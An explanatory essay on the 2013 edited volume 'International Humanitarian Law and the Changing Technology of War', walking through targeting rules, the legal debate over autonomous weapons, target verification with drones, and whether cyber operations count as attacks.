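# International Humanitarian Law and the Changing Technology of War (2013), edited by Dan Saxon

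## The book and the legal rules it applies

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, limits how states and armed groups fight wars. Its main written rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that covers wars between states. Armed drones and attacks through computer networks became common only decades later. *International Humanitarian Law and the Changing Technology of War* collects thirteen chapters on how IHL applies to these newer ways of fighting. Dan Saxon edited the book, and Martinus Nijhoff published it in March 2013 as volume 41 of its International Humanitarian Law Series. It has 357 pages and a foreword by the law professor Michael Schmitt.

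The contributors are scholars and military officers who wrote partly for armed forces. According to the publisher's description, they recommend ways to use the new technologies lawfully and suggest changes to military doctrine, the official guidance on how forces fight. Several similar collections appeared within a few years of the book. Rain Liivoja listed a number of them in *Technological change and the evolution of the law of war* (2016) and noted that, in the wider literature, lawyers had examined at length whether existing law could cope with new weapons but had paid too little attention to how earlier weapons had changed the law.

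Saxon prosecuted war crimes at the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia from 1998 to 2010. The book began the following academic year, while Saxon was a visiting professor at Cambridge. In the preface to a later doctoral thesis, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (2016), Saxon credited Jack Beard's article *Law and War in the Virtual Era* (2009) with prompting the book.

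Beard, a former Pentagon lawyer, began by contrasting two air campaigns. In the Second World War, American crews burned whole districts of Tokyo with little information about their targets and no lawyer involved in the decision. In 2001, on the first night of the war in Afghanistan, the United States appeared to have a chance to kill the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, with a Predator drone over Kabul. Military lawyers reportedly warned that the strike would probably cause excessive civilian casualties, and the commanders called it off. Beard concluded that although armies had bought drones to see more and hit more, the drones' cameras also showed them the civilians near a target and left a record of what they had known. According to the Cybersecurity Wiki's synopsis of the article, states were losing some of their old excuses for attacks that killed too many civilians.

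Beard also conceded that drones let a military attack many more targets. The Kabul case depended on a crew watching the screen and lawyers who could object in time. It is much less obvious that better sensors strengthen the law when nobody is watching.

That was becoming a practical worry when the book appeared. In *Autonomy in the Battlespace*, the book's fourth chapter, Markus Wagner (2012) reports that the American military had 167 unmanned aircraft in 2002 and more than 7,000 a decade later. Yearly American spending on buying and developing them rose from $667 million in fiscal year 2001 to $3.9 billion in fiscal year 2012. In 2000, Congress set a goal that a third of deep-strike aircraft should be unmanned by 2010, and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. In a 2009 plan, the Pentagon called for machines that would do more and more of the tactical work themselves.

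Saxon arranged the chapters after the first by technology: autonomous systems, information, cyber operations and "non-lethal" weapons. Sorting them by the decision each one bears on gives slightly different groups.

| Decision | Chapters |
| --- | --- |
| How does an unwritten rule for a new technology come about? | Robert Heinsch (1) |
| May armed forces use this weapon? | Bill Boothby (2), David Akerson (3) and Wagner (4) on autonomy; Neil Davison (12) on "non-lethal" weapons |
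| Is this attack lawful, and has the attacker checked enough? | Kimberly Trapp (6) and Darren Stewart (7) on data; David Turns (9), Michael Newton (10) and Heather Harrison Dinniss (11) on cyber operations |
| Who supervises, and who answers for a violation? | Alexander Bolt (5) on legal advisers; Charles Garraway (8) on commanders |
| Where are technology and doctrine taking war? | David Fidler (13) |

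Davison's paper covers the legal and policy issues around weapons "described as" non-lethal. The title's wording matters because calling a weapon non-lethal does not settle whether it is lawful. States banned blinding laser weapons by treaty in 1995, even though these weapons are designed to blind rather than kill.

Fidler's closing chapter covers technology, doctrine and IHL after the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and its title includes a question about less lethal and less destructive war. Afghanistan shows why doctrine matters as well as technology. The treaty rules stayed the same, but foreign forces there, as Wagner recounts, changed their conduct considerably after a series of strikes hit civilians and the Afghan government protested.

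### Four rules and one bridge

Bridges are the standard example of a target that is both civilian and military. Suppose an enemy army moves ammunition across a bridge at night, and people from a nearby town drive across it during the day. A commander wants to destroy the bridge with a missile.

The first legal check, known as a weapons review, took place years earlier. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A missile that nobody can aim at a specific military objective would fail the review, because Article 51(4) classes attacks with such weapons as indiscriminate. Passing the review clears the missile as a type of weapon but doesn't establish that using it against this bridge is lawful.

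Article 48 sets out the rule of distinction, which requires the parties to a war to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 protects individual civilians except while they take a direct part in hostilities. A local man who operates a machine gun to defend the bridge is a lawful target while he is at the gun.

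Under Article 52(2), the bridge is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. It must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, where "purpose" means intended future use. Destroying it must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The ammunition trucks satisfy the first condition. But if the enemy army left the valley last week and isn't coming back, destroying the bridge no longer offers that advantage, and the bridge is a civilian object again. A target list can therefore go out of date even if the bridge itself hasn't changed. If there is doubt about an object that normally serves civilian purposes, Article 52(3) requires the attacker to presume that it is civilian.

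Suppose the trucks are still running. Article 57 then requires the planners to take precautions in attack. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, which here might mean watching the traffic for several nights, and they must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimize civilian harm. Say they expect two civilian deaths if they strike at 3 a.m. and thirty if they strike at 8 a.m., with the same military result. If the 3 a.m. strike is feasible, Article 57 rules out the later one, whether or not thirty deaths would be too many.

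The two expected deaths still count under the rule of proportionality. Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) forbid an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty does not define "excessive" or specify how many civilian deaths destroying an ammunition truck would justify. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor admitted how hard the comparison is. Wagner adds that military commanders can disagree with one another, and would most certainly disagree with a human rights lawyer.

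The comparison is based on what the attacker expects before the strike. If a bus that nobody could have foreseen drives onto the bridge at the last second, its passengers' deaths do not by themselves make the strike unlawful. An attacker who expected excessive harm has broken the rule even if nobody dies.

Planners must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. The duties continue after the order is given. If the bus comes into view while the crew can still stop the attack, and the passengers' deaths would be excessive, Article 57(2)(b) requires the crew to cancel or suspend the attack.

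The lawyers' reported objection to the Kabul strike of 2001 concerned the people around Mullah Omar, so the issue was proportionality. The target may well have passed the test of distinction. A military's own rules of engagement can be stricter than the law, and they can change during a war.

### How the rules come to bind states

A treaty binds the states that consent to it. The United States, which operated the Predator over Kabul, has signed Additional Protocol I but never ratified it. The Protocol also covers only international armed conflicts, and much of the fighting that made drones famous was against insurgents.

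Customary international law closes much of this gap. It consists of unwritten rules that bind states because states follow them and accept them as law. Both the practice and the acceptance are necessary. If every government avoided a certain missile because it was too expensive, no rule would form, because none of them would be acting from a sense of legal duty, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. A treaty provision can also become custom, and it then applies to states that never joined the treaty.

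The central rules on attacks have become customary law. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice counted distinction among the "intransgressible principles of international customary law", and the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission later found that Article 48 expresses custom. Wagner treats proportionality as customary as well. Neither rule is limited to a particular technology, so a state cannot escape them by inventing a weapon unknown to the drafters in 1977. However, the International Committee of the Red Cross accepts in *New technologies and warfare* that the general wording of an old rule may not be clear enough given a new weapon's particular features.

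It is harder to show that custom has produced a new rule for a particular technology, such as a ban on one kind of autonomous weapon. Heinsch's chapter, "Methodology of Law-Making", discusses custom and new military technologies. The difficulty is easiest to see in the general debate about method, which Saxon later summarized. The traditional approach infers rules from what states do consistently over time. The more recent one gives greater weight to what states say, such as in multilateral treaties and United Nations resolutions, so it can recognize a rule much faster. The lawyers Bruno Simma and Philip Alston objected that this produces "instant" custom with a doubtful connection to how states behave. Jonathan Charney defended it as better suited to a world in which many states can speak in common forums, whereas a few interested powers had once made custom for everyone.

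New weapons sharpen this disagreement. If only a handful of states own a weapon and none has used it in war, there is hardly any conduct from which to infer a customary rule, and what there is may be secret. Declarations are plentiful by comparison, but a government can easily condemn a weapon it has no prospect of building. In its 1969 *North Sea Continental Shelf* judgment, the International Court of Justice accepted that custom can form quickly, provided that participation is widespread and representative and includes the states whose interests the rule specially affects. For advanced weapons, those would presumably include the states that make them, so the silence or opposition of a few military powers could matter a great deal. *Getting it right?*, a post from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, proposes looking for practice closer to the fighting and among the people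 who do it, as a partial remedy.

### Remotely operated, automated and autonomous weapons

The bridge example assumed a human being at every step. Wagner sorts unmanned weapons into three categories according to where that person has gone.

With a remotely operated weapon, a person decides on each attack from a distance. Crews control armed aircraft such as the MQ-1 Predator and MQ-9 Reaper by satellite link, sometimes from thousands of miles away. One operator may handle more than one vehicle, but Wagner considers the line of responsibility clear because a human still chooses whether and how to attack.

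An automated weapon has no operator during its use. People load the data beforehand, and the weapon then fires or detonates on pre-set cues. Wagner's early examples are the V-1 and V-2, which Germany launched at Britain in the Second World War, and his modern ones include automated sentry guns. Much of the legal risk comes from the cues. Setting a sentry gun to fire at anything warm that crosses a line fails the requirement of distinction, because the gun would fire at civilians as well as combatants.

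Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Wagner could point to no fielded example, but a hypothetical one would be an aircraft that patrols a district, identifies enemy vehicles on its own, and chooses which weapon to use and when to attack. People would still fuel and arm it. But the judgments that Articles 52 and 57 call for on the day of the attack would be built into its software, so programmers would have to make them in advance, for situations they could only guess at.

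Wagner wrote in 2012 that no autonomous weapon system had yet been deployed in combat. His claim doesn't cover later years, and whether it was true even in 2012 depends on how autonomy is defined. The definition just given follows a Pentagon directive that Saxon adopted in 2016. A sentry gun that detects an intruder and fires without anyone's approval arguably meets it, but Wagner calls the same gun automated because its programmers fixed the cues it responds to. British doctrine, as Saxon reported it, reserved the word "autonomous" for a system able to understand "higher level intent and direction", which would exclude far more weapons.

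One machine can also move between categories. Wagner gives the example of the Global Hawk, a surveillance aircraft that flies either under remote control or automatically, and he accepts that some systems may be able to work in all three modes. Saxon came to think that fixed labels miss too much of how such systems behave in war. The labels still help identify the human decision in a given attack, provided one asks which mode the weapon was in when it fired.

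## Deciding whether an autonomous weapon may be used

Wagner, Boothby and Akerson reach different conclusions about autonomous weapons. Wagner thinks the law permits them only against remote targets where civilians are very unlikely to be present, which makes them useless for most of what armies do. Boothby concludes, according to Saxon's later summary of the chapter, that using them will be lawful in at least some situations, depending on what the technology can do. Akerson wants offensive autonomous weapons prohibited.

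In a footnote, Wagner attributes to Akerson the argument that offensive autonomous weapons warrant a "positive" prohibition, meaning one that states expressly lay down, similar to the ban on blinding weapons. States prohibited blinding weapons because they found them repulsive. The title of Akerson's chapter, "The Illegality of Offensive Lethal Autonomy", sounds like a claim that offensive autonomous weapons are already illegal. Akerson may also think so, since a treaty can spell out a ban that follows from older principles, but Wagner's one-sentence account supports only the claim that they ought to be banned.

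If the weapons are already illegal, a weapons review should reject them today. If they only ought to be illegal, governments may keep building them until they agree on a treaty, and those that refuse to join may continue after that, unless the ban becomes customary law.

The Martens Clause might allow revulsion at a weapon to make it illegal without a new treaty. The clause, which dates from 1899, protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers. Human Rights Watch relied on it in *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher replied in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that the clause only fills gaps, and that treaties and custom now leave very few. Schmitt, who wrote the foreword to Saxon's book, and Thurnher, an American army officer, were both teaching at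 the US Naval War College at the time.

They also doubted that the ban on blinding lasers was a good precedent for banning autonomous weapons. It was the only contemporary case they knew of in which states had banned a weapon before anyone fielded it, and armies gave up little, because lasers that blind temporarily can generally do the same job. Autonomous weapons could react faster, and they don't depend on a radio link that an enemy can jam. Armed forces would therefore give up much more under a ban on autonomous weapons, even if people found both weapons equally repulsive.

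Akerson's word "offensive" would also need a definition. The existing rules don't supply one, because Article 49 of Additional Protocol I counts violence against the adversary as an attack "whether in offence or in defence". The proposal presumably wouldn't cover a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, but it is less clear whether it would cover an autonomous drone that patrols just behind its own side's front line.

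### Wagner's argument

Wagner notes that weapons in 2012 could already use software to compare a target with stored features, such as shape and dimensions, and attack once enough matched. He expected this matching to become accurate enough for certain types of target in the near future.

People are much harder to classify, because their status often depends on what they are doing and why. A man with a rifle may be a fighter or a hunter. Children whom fighters have forced to carry weapons may look like combatants from a low-flying aircraft. John Canning had proposed that machines should target only weapons, never people, but Wagner replies that this may not protect a hunter holding a rifle.

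Wagner's main example is a raid on a village whose inhabitants carry the kirpan, a dagger that Sikhs wear for religious reasons. Acting on a false tip that insurgents are hiding in a house, soldiers are about to enter the compound when some boys with kirpans chase a ball towards the gate. Their father realizes what is happening, screams at them to stay away, in a language the soldiers don't understand, and heads for the gate to protect them. Wagner expects a human to see a ball game and a frightened parent, whereas software that relies on measurable features might register armed figures approaching quickly, with another agitated person on the way.

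Even if the software gets all of that right, it still has to apply the rule of proportionality. The weapon would have to put a value on the military advantage, decide how much civilian loss is acceptable, and weigh the two against each other. It would have to do this when selecting the target, when choosing the munition, and again during the strike. Wagner attributes part of the difficulty to the law, since states have discussed the comparison at length without agreeing on a formula. The military advantage and the civilian loss also keep changing during a battle.

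Wagner illustrates the disagreement with a story from P. W. Singer's book *Wired for War*. A general spent two hours in his office watching live video of a compound on another continent. Insurgents openly carrying weapons were going in and out, and civilians were there too. The general ordered the compound destroyed, reasoning that the civilians could see the insurgents and should have known it was now a legitimate target.

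That reasoning confuses the status of the compound with the status of the civilians inside. The insurgents' use of the compound can make it a military objective, but it doesn't turn the civilians into fighters, so their expected deaths still count against the strike. Whether the strike was lawful depends on how many civilians the general expected to kill and what he expected to gain, and Wagner reports neither. He says only that the general applied the law in a debatable way. He uses the case to ask whose analysis a programmer should copy if a senior officer with two hours of footage can reach such a contestable answer.

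With an autonomous weapon, the programmers make the decision that a pilot or drone operator would otherwise make. They would also have to program in rules of engagement that can change during a war. Whenever important information was missing, the weapon would have to abort or ask a human. Wagner concludes that commanders could use a fully autonomous weapon only if they were certain, at the start of the mission, that the target was remote and the potential for civilian involvement was minimal.

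### What better software changes

Part of this argument, which Wagner qualified with "at least at this stage," described the software of 2012 and is now dated. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "The Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, writes that autonomous weapons are no longer science fiction and that armed forces have already used weapons with a fully autonomous mode offensively. According to Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, machines can now match clothing to an enemy uniform and reliably recognize gestures of surrender, such as laying down arms and raising hands. Some existing weapons can do part of this.

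The village raid looks different too. The soldiers in the story can't understand the father, whereas a machine with translation software might. A machine also has no life of its own to protect. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that it could hold its fire until someone shot at it, and in Wagner's village that would save the boys. (It works less well if the machine is there to protect soldiers standing next to it, who would bear the risk of the delay.)

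Soldiers can also misread a situation. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. Schmitt and Thurnher cite the case as evidence that human judgement can be less reliable than instruments in combat. When they discuss proportionality, they add that the law holds both humans and machines to a standard of reasonableness, not perfection. Wagner concedes that a human could also misjudge the man with the rifle.

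For civil wars, where fighters often wear no uniform, Wood suggests treating people as civilians until they visibly take a direct part in hostilities. Software can look for someone aiming a weapon at friendly troops. It would probably miss a lookout or a person directing mortar fire by mobile phone, and a weapon programmed to be cautious would not attack either of them. This caution keeps the weapon within the law but makes it less useful, roughly as Wagner predicted.

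Better recognition wouldn't resolve the rest of his argument. Correctly identifying every person in the general's compound still wouldn't establish how many of their deaths the target justified. A model trained on the decisions of experienced commanders might imitate them very well, but someone would have to choose the commanders, and the general with the video feed was presumably experienced too. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, a chapter on military uses of AI, starts from the same difficulty, that the law of targeting is relatively indeterminate while AI needs clear parameters. If armed forces set the parameters themselves, soldiers may come to treat them as the law.

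### Making the judgement before launch

Schmitt and Thurnher respond to Wagner by name. They accept that machines are unlikely to make the law's subjective judgements for the foreseeable future, but argue that this does not make the weapons unlawful, because people will still make those judgements, just earlier.

Schmitt and Thurnher begin by separating the legality of a weapon from the legality of its use. In the Gulf War of 1990–91, Iraq fired Scud missiles towards cities, although they were too inaccurate to hit the military targets there reliably. Those attacks were unlawful, but the Scud itself was lawful because Iraq could also have used it against troops in open desert. By the same logic, they argue, commanders may lawfully use an autonomous weapon that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier against a tank formation in a remote desert, or launch it from a warship on the high seas far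 from shipping routes. They therefore call an outright ban "insupportable as a matter of law, policy, and operational good sense". They accept that some designs would fail a weapons review. An anti-personnel weapon meant for cities, where soldiers and civilians mix, would be unlawful from the start if it couldn't tell them apart.

Striking tanks in the desert is almost exactly the case Wagner allows. Both sides would permit that strike, but they disagree about how different the circumstances can be before using such a weapon becomes unlawful.

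Commanders can make more uses of an autonomous weapon lawful by restricting it before launch, because each restriction removes situations the weapon would otherwise have to assess on its own. Schmitt and Thurnher discuss limits on area, time and type of target. For example, a commander could confine an autonomous tank-hunting aircraft to one valley, either by programming a boundary or by giving it too little fuel to go further. The commander could also end the mission after two hours, because few places stay free of civilians for long. The software could permit attacks only on vehicles that match a particular tank, and another drone could locate the enemy column beforehand.

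In the book, Boothby answers that legality depends on the technology's capacity, which allows for this approach. His separate article, *Some legal challenges posed by remote attack* (2013), holds that the existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to autonomous attack, and that states must use them to evaluate the new technology. In a note, Boothby refers readers to work by Tony Gillespie and Robin West on the technical requirements that must be met before autonomous attack is "likely to become legally acceptable". This position is fairly close to that of Wagner, who cites a 2009 book by Boothby as taking a view similar to his own about remote targets.

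Military planners already estimate civilian casualties from a weapon's precision and blast, the probability that people are inside nearby buildings, and what those buildings are made of. Schmitt and Thurnher see no obstacle to software making this estimate. However, the estimate only determines how senior an officer must approve the strike. That officer then judges proportionality by weighing the expected harm against the military advantage. For an autonomous weapon, a human would set a ceiling on civilian casualties in advance. Their example is one civilian per enemy tank, which they think would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. More advanced software might raise the ceiling for a concentration of tanks, or adjust it according to whether a tank was heading towards the front or away from it. If destroying a tank no longer justified any civilian deaths, the commander would have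 to refrain from launching a weapon with a fixed ceiling.

This partly answers Wagner's point about the missing formula. A commander who sets the ceiling low enough can stay within the law without knowing exactly where the legal limit lies. But the ceiling works best for targets like tanks, whose military value is fairly easy to estimate. The value of destroying the general's compound depends on who is inside and what they are planning, and a low ceiling would rule out many strikes that a well-informed human could lawfully order.

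A weapon's settings can also go out of date. A commander may program the weapon around a village's daily routine, and the villagers may change their routine while the weapon is in the air. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that the decision to use an autonomous weapon generally becomes less reasonable the longer it operates after the last human input. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy required designers to make such weapons finish engagements within the time commanders intended, or else stop or seek human input.

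Under Article 57, a commander must compare even a well-restricted autonomous weapon with the alternatives. If a piloted aircraft could do the same job with less harm to civilians and no significant extra risk to its crew, the commander may not send the autonomous one. If the autonomous weapon would cause less harm, Article 57 can be a reason to use it.

### Whether a person must judge at the moment of attack

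Wood takes that comparison further with the example of an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians such as cleaners and secretaries inside. Wood assumes that destroying it would justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A precision-guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small autonomous drone that recognizes uniforms would kill the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that using the bomb would be illegal if the drone was available.

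The obvious objection is that the drone aims at the cleaner, whereas the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally. Wood replies that critics misread the rule of distinction, which governs attacks and binds the people who carry them out. The attacker has directed both weapons at the command centre, and the bomb can't distinguish between people. This is a good reply to the claim that autonomous weapons are indiscriminate by nature, but a weaker one to Wagner, whose conclusion was already about the circumstances in which commanders may use them.

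The comparison with the bomb also doesn't settle the case of the cleaner. Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. Schmitt and Thurnher, who don't oppose autonomous weapons, say that such a weapon should not fire where a reasonable attacker with the same information would hold back. Wood gives the drone only "medium reliability" at recognizing weapons, and a reasonable soldier who was that unsure whether a mop was a weapon might well wait. The drone may still be better than the bomb, but its owner would have to set it to fire less readily before relying on that comparison.

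More fundamentally, Wood argues that a machine cannot "attack" in the legal sense, because it has no agency. It executes a process, as a guided missile does, so the decision that must be lawful is the human's decision to deploy it. If that is right, it answers one objection to autonomous weapons but places a heavy burden on the person launching one, who must be satisfied about every target it might select, over the whole area and for the whole mission.

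Article 57 is ambiguous about whether that person may then stop monitoring the weapon. The duties to verify the target and choose the means fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which fits a judgement made before launch. But the duty to cancel or suspend an attack arises once it "becomes apparent" that the attack would be unlawful, and Article 57(2)(b) doesn't specify to whom. On one reading, software that detects a bus and aborts the attack would satisfy this duty. On another, a commander who sends out a weapon that nobody can supervise has given up the ability to comply.

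Armed forces have long used weapons they couldn't call back, such as artillery shells, so the second reading can't be right for every weapon. But a person firing a shell has usually chosen what to hit, whereas an autonomous weapon may be launched before anyone knows which vehicle it will destroy. A judgement made at launch can reasonably cover attacks on the tanks in one valley over the next two hours, but it is much less convincing if it has to cover attacks on any military vehicle in a province over the next month.

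The duty to take feasible precautions probably matters more here than the grammar of Article 57(2)(b). If a reliable link would let an operator watch an attack and abort it with little military disadvantage, keeping that link seems to be a feasible precaution. Schmitt and Thurnher expect such cases to become rarer because enemies are getting better at jamming links, supervising each aircraft takes many people, and combat may become too fast for humans to follow.

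Saxon's 2016 thesis treats that last development as the main danger. Saxon accepts that armed forces could use autonomous weapons lawfully in certain circumstances. But when weapons react within milliseconds, people can no longer notice a bad decision in time to stop it. Saxon argues that delegating complex, value-based judgements to such weapons violates human dignity and therefore international law. This mainly means the dignity of the people whose reasoning the machine displaces, rather than the victim's, so a lower error rate would not answer the objection. The argument does challenge the idea of making every judgement before launch, but its legal basis is less settled. Distinction and proportionality are established rules, whereas Saxon has to derive a duty to preserve human reasoning from the broader concept of dignity.

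## Checking targets with more data and attacking through computer networks

The duty to verify a target applies to every attack, whether or not it uses an autonomous weapon. Boothby notes in *Some legal challenges posed by remote attack* that the United Kingdom reads "everything feasible" in Article 57 as whatever is "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. How much checking this requires depends on the attacker's resources. In the bridge example, a force with a drone can watch the traffic for several nights, but a force with one pair of binoculars and no safe place to use them probably can't.

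Kimberly Trapp's chapter in Saxon's book, "Great Resources Mean Great Responsibility", offers a framework for assessing compliance with Additional Protocol I in the information age. Darren Stewart's chapter covers how armed forces can use data in operations to comply with IHL when information is practically unlimited.

### More sensors and more checking

In *Know Your Enemy*, Marchant (2019) compares American, British and German practice, largely by examining strikes that hit the wrong people. Marchant argues that better surveillance technology has tightened the standard for verifying targets over two decades, but concedes that the standard is still far from clear. States keep their targeting procedures secret, so the change is hard to document.

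The existing rule mostly covers drones without the need for a new one. If a force must do what is feasible to check a target, and a drone makes more checks feasible, then a force with a drone must make more checks. A rich army can therefore break the law by skipping a check that a poor army could not have made.

A poor army that can't resolve its doubts about whether the enemy is using a bridge must presume that the bridge is civilian and leave it alone. Having few sensors therefore reduces the number of strikes it can lawfully carry out. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission held Eritrea liable for civilian deaths and injuries from its 1998 air strikes on Mekele, after finding that Eritrea had not taken all feasible precautions. The commission relied partly on adverse inferences, so a government can't assume that staying silent about its checks will protect it.

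A military may own drones but have none available to check a target. If the only drone nearby is protecting a patrol under fire, the British reading of "feasible" would presumably let a commander leave it there. In a coalition, an ally may have the missing information, and Marchant asks whether coalition partners must share intelligence to comply with the law. If a commander could get an ally's footage by phoning, making the call seems feasible. But the commander can't check footage that the ally refuses to release.

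More data can also make checking worse. In February 2010, American helicopters killed civilians in an Afghan convoy that a Predator crew had been tracking. An American inquiry, which Boothby's article cites, faulted the drone crew and ground commanders. Military officials later said information overload had contributed, because the crew had to watch the video while keeping up with dozens of messages and radio calls.

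Waiting an hour for an analyst to review footage of a convoy is feasible if the convoy poses no immediate threat, but it may not be if the convoy is about to attack friendly troops. The question is harder when a force always has more video than it can watch because it bought cameras without hiring enough analysts. Article 57 doesn't specify a staffing level, but it would be odd if a shortage of the force's own making were a complete excuse. The British military manual places the duty to take precautions on anyone with discretion over how an attack is carried out, from a commander-in-chief to a soldier who opens fire on their own initiative. With so many people responsible, each may assume that someone else has watched the recording.

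Staff can't fill every gap in their information by watching more video. Boothby notes that an enemy may corrupt the image or deceive the sensors. Marchant warns against relying too heavily on technology and discusses using phone data to find targets. A phone's signal can locate the handset but doesn't identify the person carrying it.

### Whether a blackout is an attack

The Article 57 duty to verify targets applies to attacks, which Article 49 defines as "acts of violence against the adversary". Typing a command isn't obviously violent, and David Turns's chapter addresses how IHL's concept of "attack" applies to cyber war.

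Schmitt (2012), in *"Attack" as a Term of Art in International Law*, distinguishes an "armed attack", which allows a state to use force in self-defence, from an "attack" under Article 49, which is an operation within a war and triggers the rules on targeting. A state could therefore carry out thousands of attacks in the second sense during a war that began with a single armed attack.

Suppose two states are already at war, and one wants to black out an enemy air base for a night. The base shares a power grid with a hospital. A military cyber unit, with help from civilian volunteers, writes malware that shuts down the grid's control computers. Nothing burns or breaks, and engineers can restore power the next day by reinstalling software.

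A separate article, *Cyber Warfare and the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Turns, 2012), argues that the violence of a cyber attack lies in its results. Pressing "Enter" is harmless in itself, but if the command disables railway signals and trains crash, it is an attack. Turns also wrote that any act of cyber warfare within an armed conflict "certainly constitutes an 'attack'". This claim is too broad and less convincing than the test based on results, because Turns's definition of cyber warfare includes computer espionage, which need not hurt anyone or damage anything.

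The *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare*, published in 2013, uses a similar test. Schmitt directed the group of experts who drew up its 95 rules and a commentary that records their disagreements. The Manual isn't a treaty and doesn't bind states. It defines a cyber attack as an operation that is reasonably expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. A loss of function counts as damage if restoring it requires replacing physical parts.

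Under that narrow test, the blackout alone is not an attack, because the engineers only have to reinstall software. But its foreseeable consequences count too. If the hospital has no working generator and patients on ventilators will probably die, the operation is an attack and the full rules on attacks apply. Israel's published position gives a similar example, in which cutting power to a military airfield is expected to make an aircraft crash.

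The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes the wider view that disabling a computer or network is an attack, whether the attacker uses a bomb or code. Under this view, the malware would count as an attack even if every generator still worked.

States remain divided on what counts as an attack. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a study for the United Nations disarmament research institute, found 24 states that had mentioned the meaning of "attack" in their published positions. They classed six as taking the narrow view, including Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom, and twelve as taking some version of the wider one. The other six had not elaborated or wanted further study. France, in the wider group, treats an operation as an attack if the targeted system stops providing its service, even temporarily and reversibly. Rodenhäuser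 (2026), in *Civilian hackers in war*, quotes a commentator who thinks the law is moving towards counting an extended loss of function as an attack. The count of states supports that view, but most states have said nothing on the question, and the twelve don't agree on how much disruption is enough.

The law on civilian data is even less settled. Suppose the malware also erases the hospital's patient records. If data are an "object", the records have the same protection from direct attack as the building. On the narrow view, only visible and tangible things are objects, so deleting the records matters legally only if it is likely to harm people or physical things, for example because doctors no longer know which patients are allergic to a drug. Biggio and Kastelic found only eleven states that had taken a position on the question. Seven treated data as an object, two did not, and two wanted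 more study. The ICRC considers the general question unresolved but argues that leaving essential civilian data unprotected would create an important gap. Biggio and Kastelic count Heather Harrison Dinniss, who wrote the book's chapter on hackers, among the supporters of the wider view, citing a 2015 article of hers.

Even if the blackout isn't an attack, the military can't ignore the hospital. The rule of distinction in Article 48 covers all military operations, not only attacks, and Article 57(1) requires "constant care" to spare civilians. Medical facilities also have special protection, and Rodenhäuser, a legal adviser at the ICRC, says this covers cyber operations below the threshold of attack. Putting the malware on the hospital's own computers would therefore be unlawful on either view. But the rule of proportionality applies only to attacks, so under the narrow view the military has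 no explicit duty to weigh the harm from the blackout against its military advantage.

### Weighing the harm from malware

Michael Newton's chapter is about proportionality and precautions in cyber attacks. We will assume that the blackout does count as an attack, because the planners expect some patients to die.

The grid can still be a lawful target. It powers the air base, so it contributes to military action, and shutting it down while the base is launching aircraft may offer a definite advantage. Turns expects that most public computer systems armies might attack will be "dual-use" in this way, meaning they are mainly civilian but have actual or potential military uses.

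The planners must then weigh the expected civilian harm against that advantage. Patients' deaths and injuries clearly count. Vaccines that spoil because their store loses refrigeration are damaged objects on any view. A water plant that stops for a day counts only if loss of function is damage or if people are likely to fall ill. The dispute over "attack" therefore affects both whether proportionality applies and which losses the planners include.

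Estimating the harm is also difficult. Turns quotes a 2009 report by the US National Research Council, which pointed out that the effects a cyber attacker wants are almost always indirect and often depend on how people respond. For example, a grid engineer who sees the control computers fail might disconnect neighbouring lines to protect them, and so black out a second hospital that the planners never considered.

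Verification therefore means finding out which lines serve the base, which serve the hospital, and how long the hospital's generators can run. Some of this requires spying inside the grid's network, which IHL doesn't prohibit. If the attackers find that they can get the same military result by switching off only the base's supply, Article 57 requires them to do that. They should also compare the malware with a bomb. Destroying a transformer could leave the hospital without mains power for months, so the law may require them to choose a reversible shutdown instead.

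That comparison assumes the malware stays where they put it. In 2023 the ICRC published eight rules for civilian hackers, one of which forbids tools that spread automatically and damage military and civilian objects indiscriminately. The prohibition comes from general IHL, so it binds the military unit too.

The defending state must also protect civilians under its control against the effects of attacks, for example by ensuring that a hospital has a reliable generator. *Principle of precautions*, from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, classes this duty as a "passive" precaution. In a 2004 background paper, which Turns also quotes, Schmitt, Harrison Dinniss and Thomas Wingfield raised the possibility that armed forces should put attractive targets on separate networks. They observed that most militaries were doing the opposite, outsourcing work and buying commercial software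 to save money.

### When volunteers lose their protection

Harrison Dinniss's chapter is about the status of "cyber warriors" and "patriotic hackers" under the laws of war. In the blackout example, the members of the military cyber unit are combatants, so the enemy may attack them but generally can't prosecute them for lawful acts of war if it captures them.

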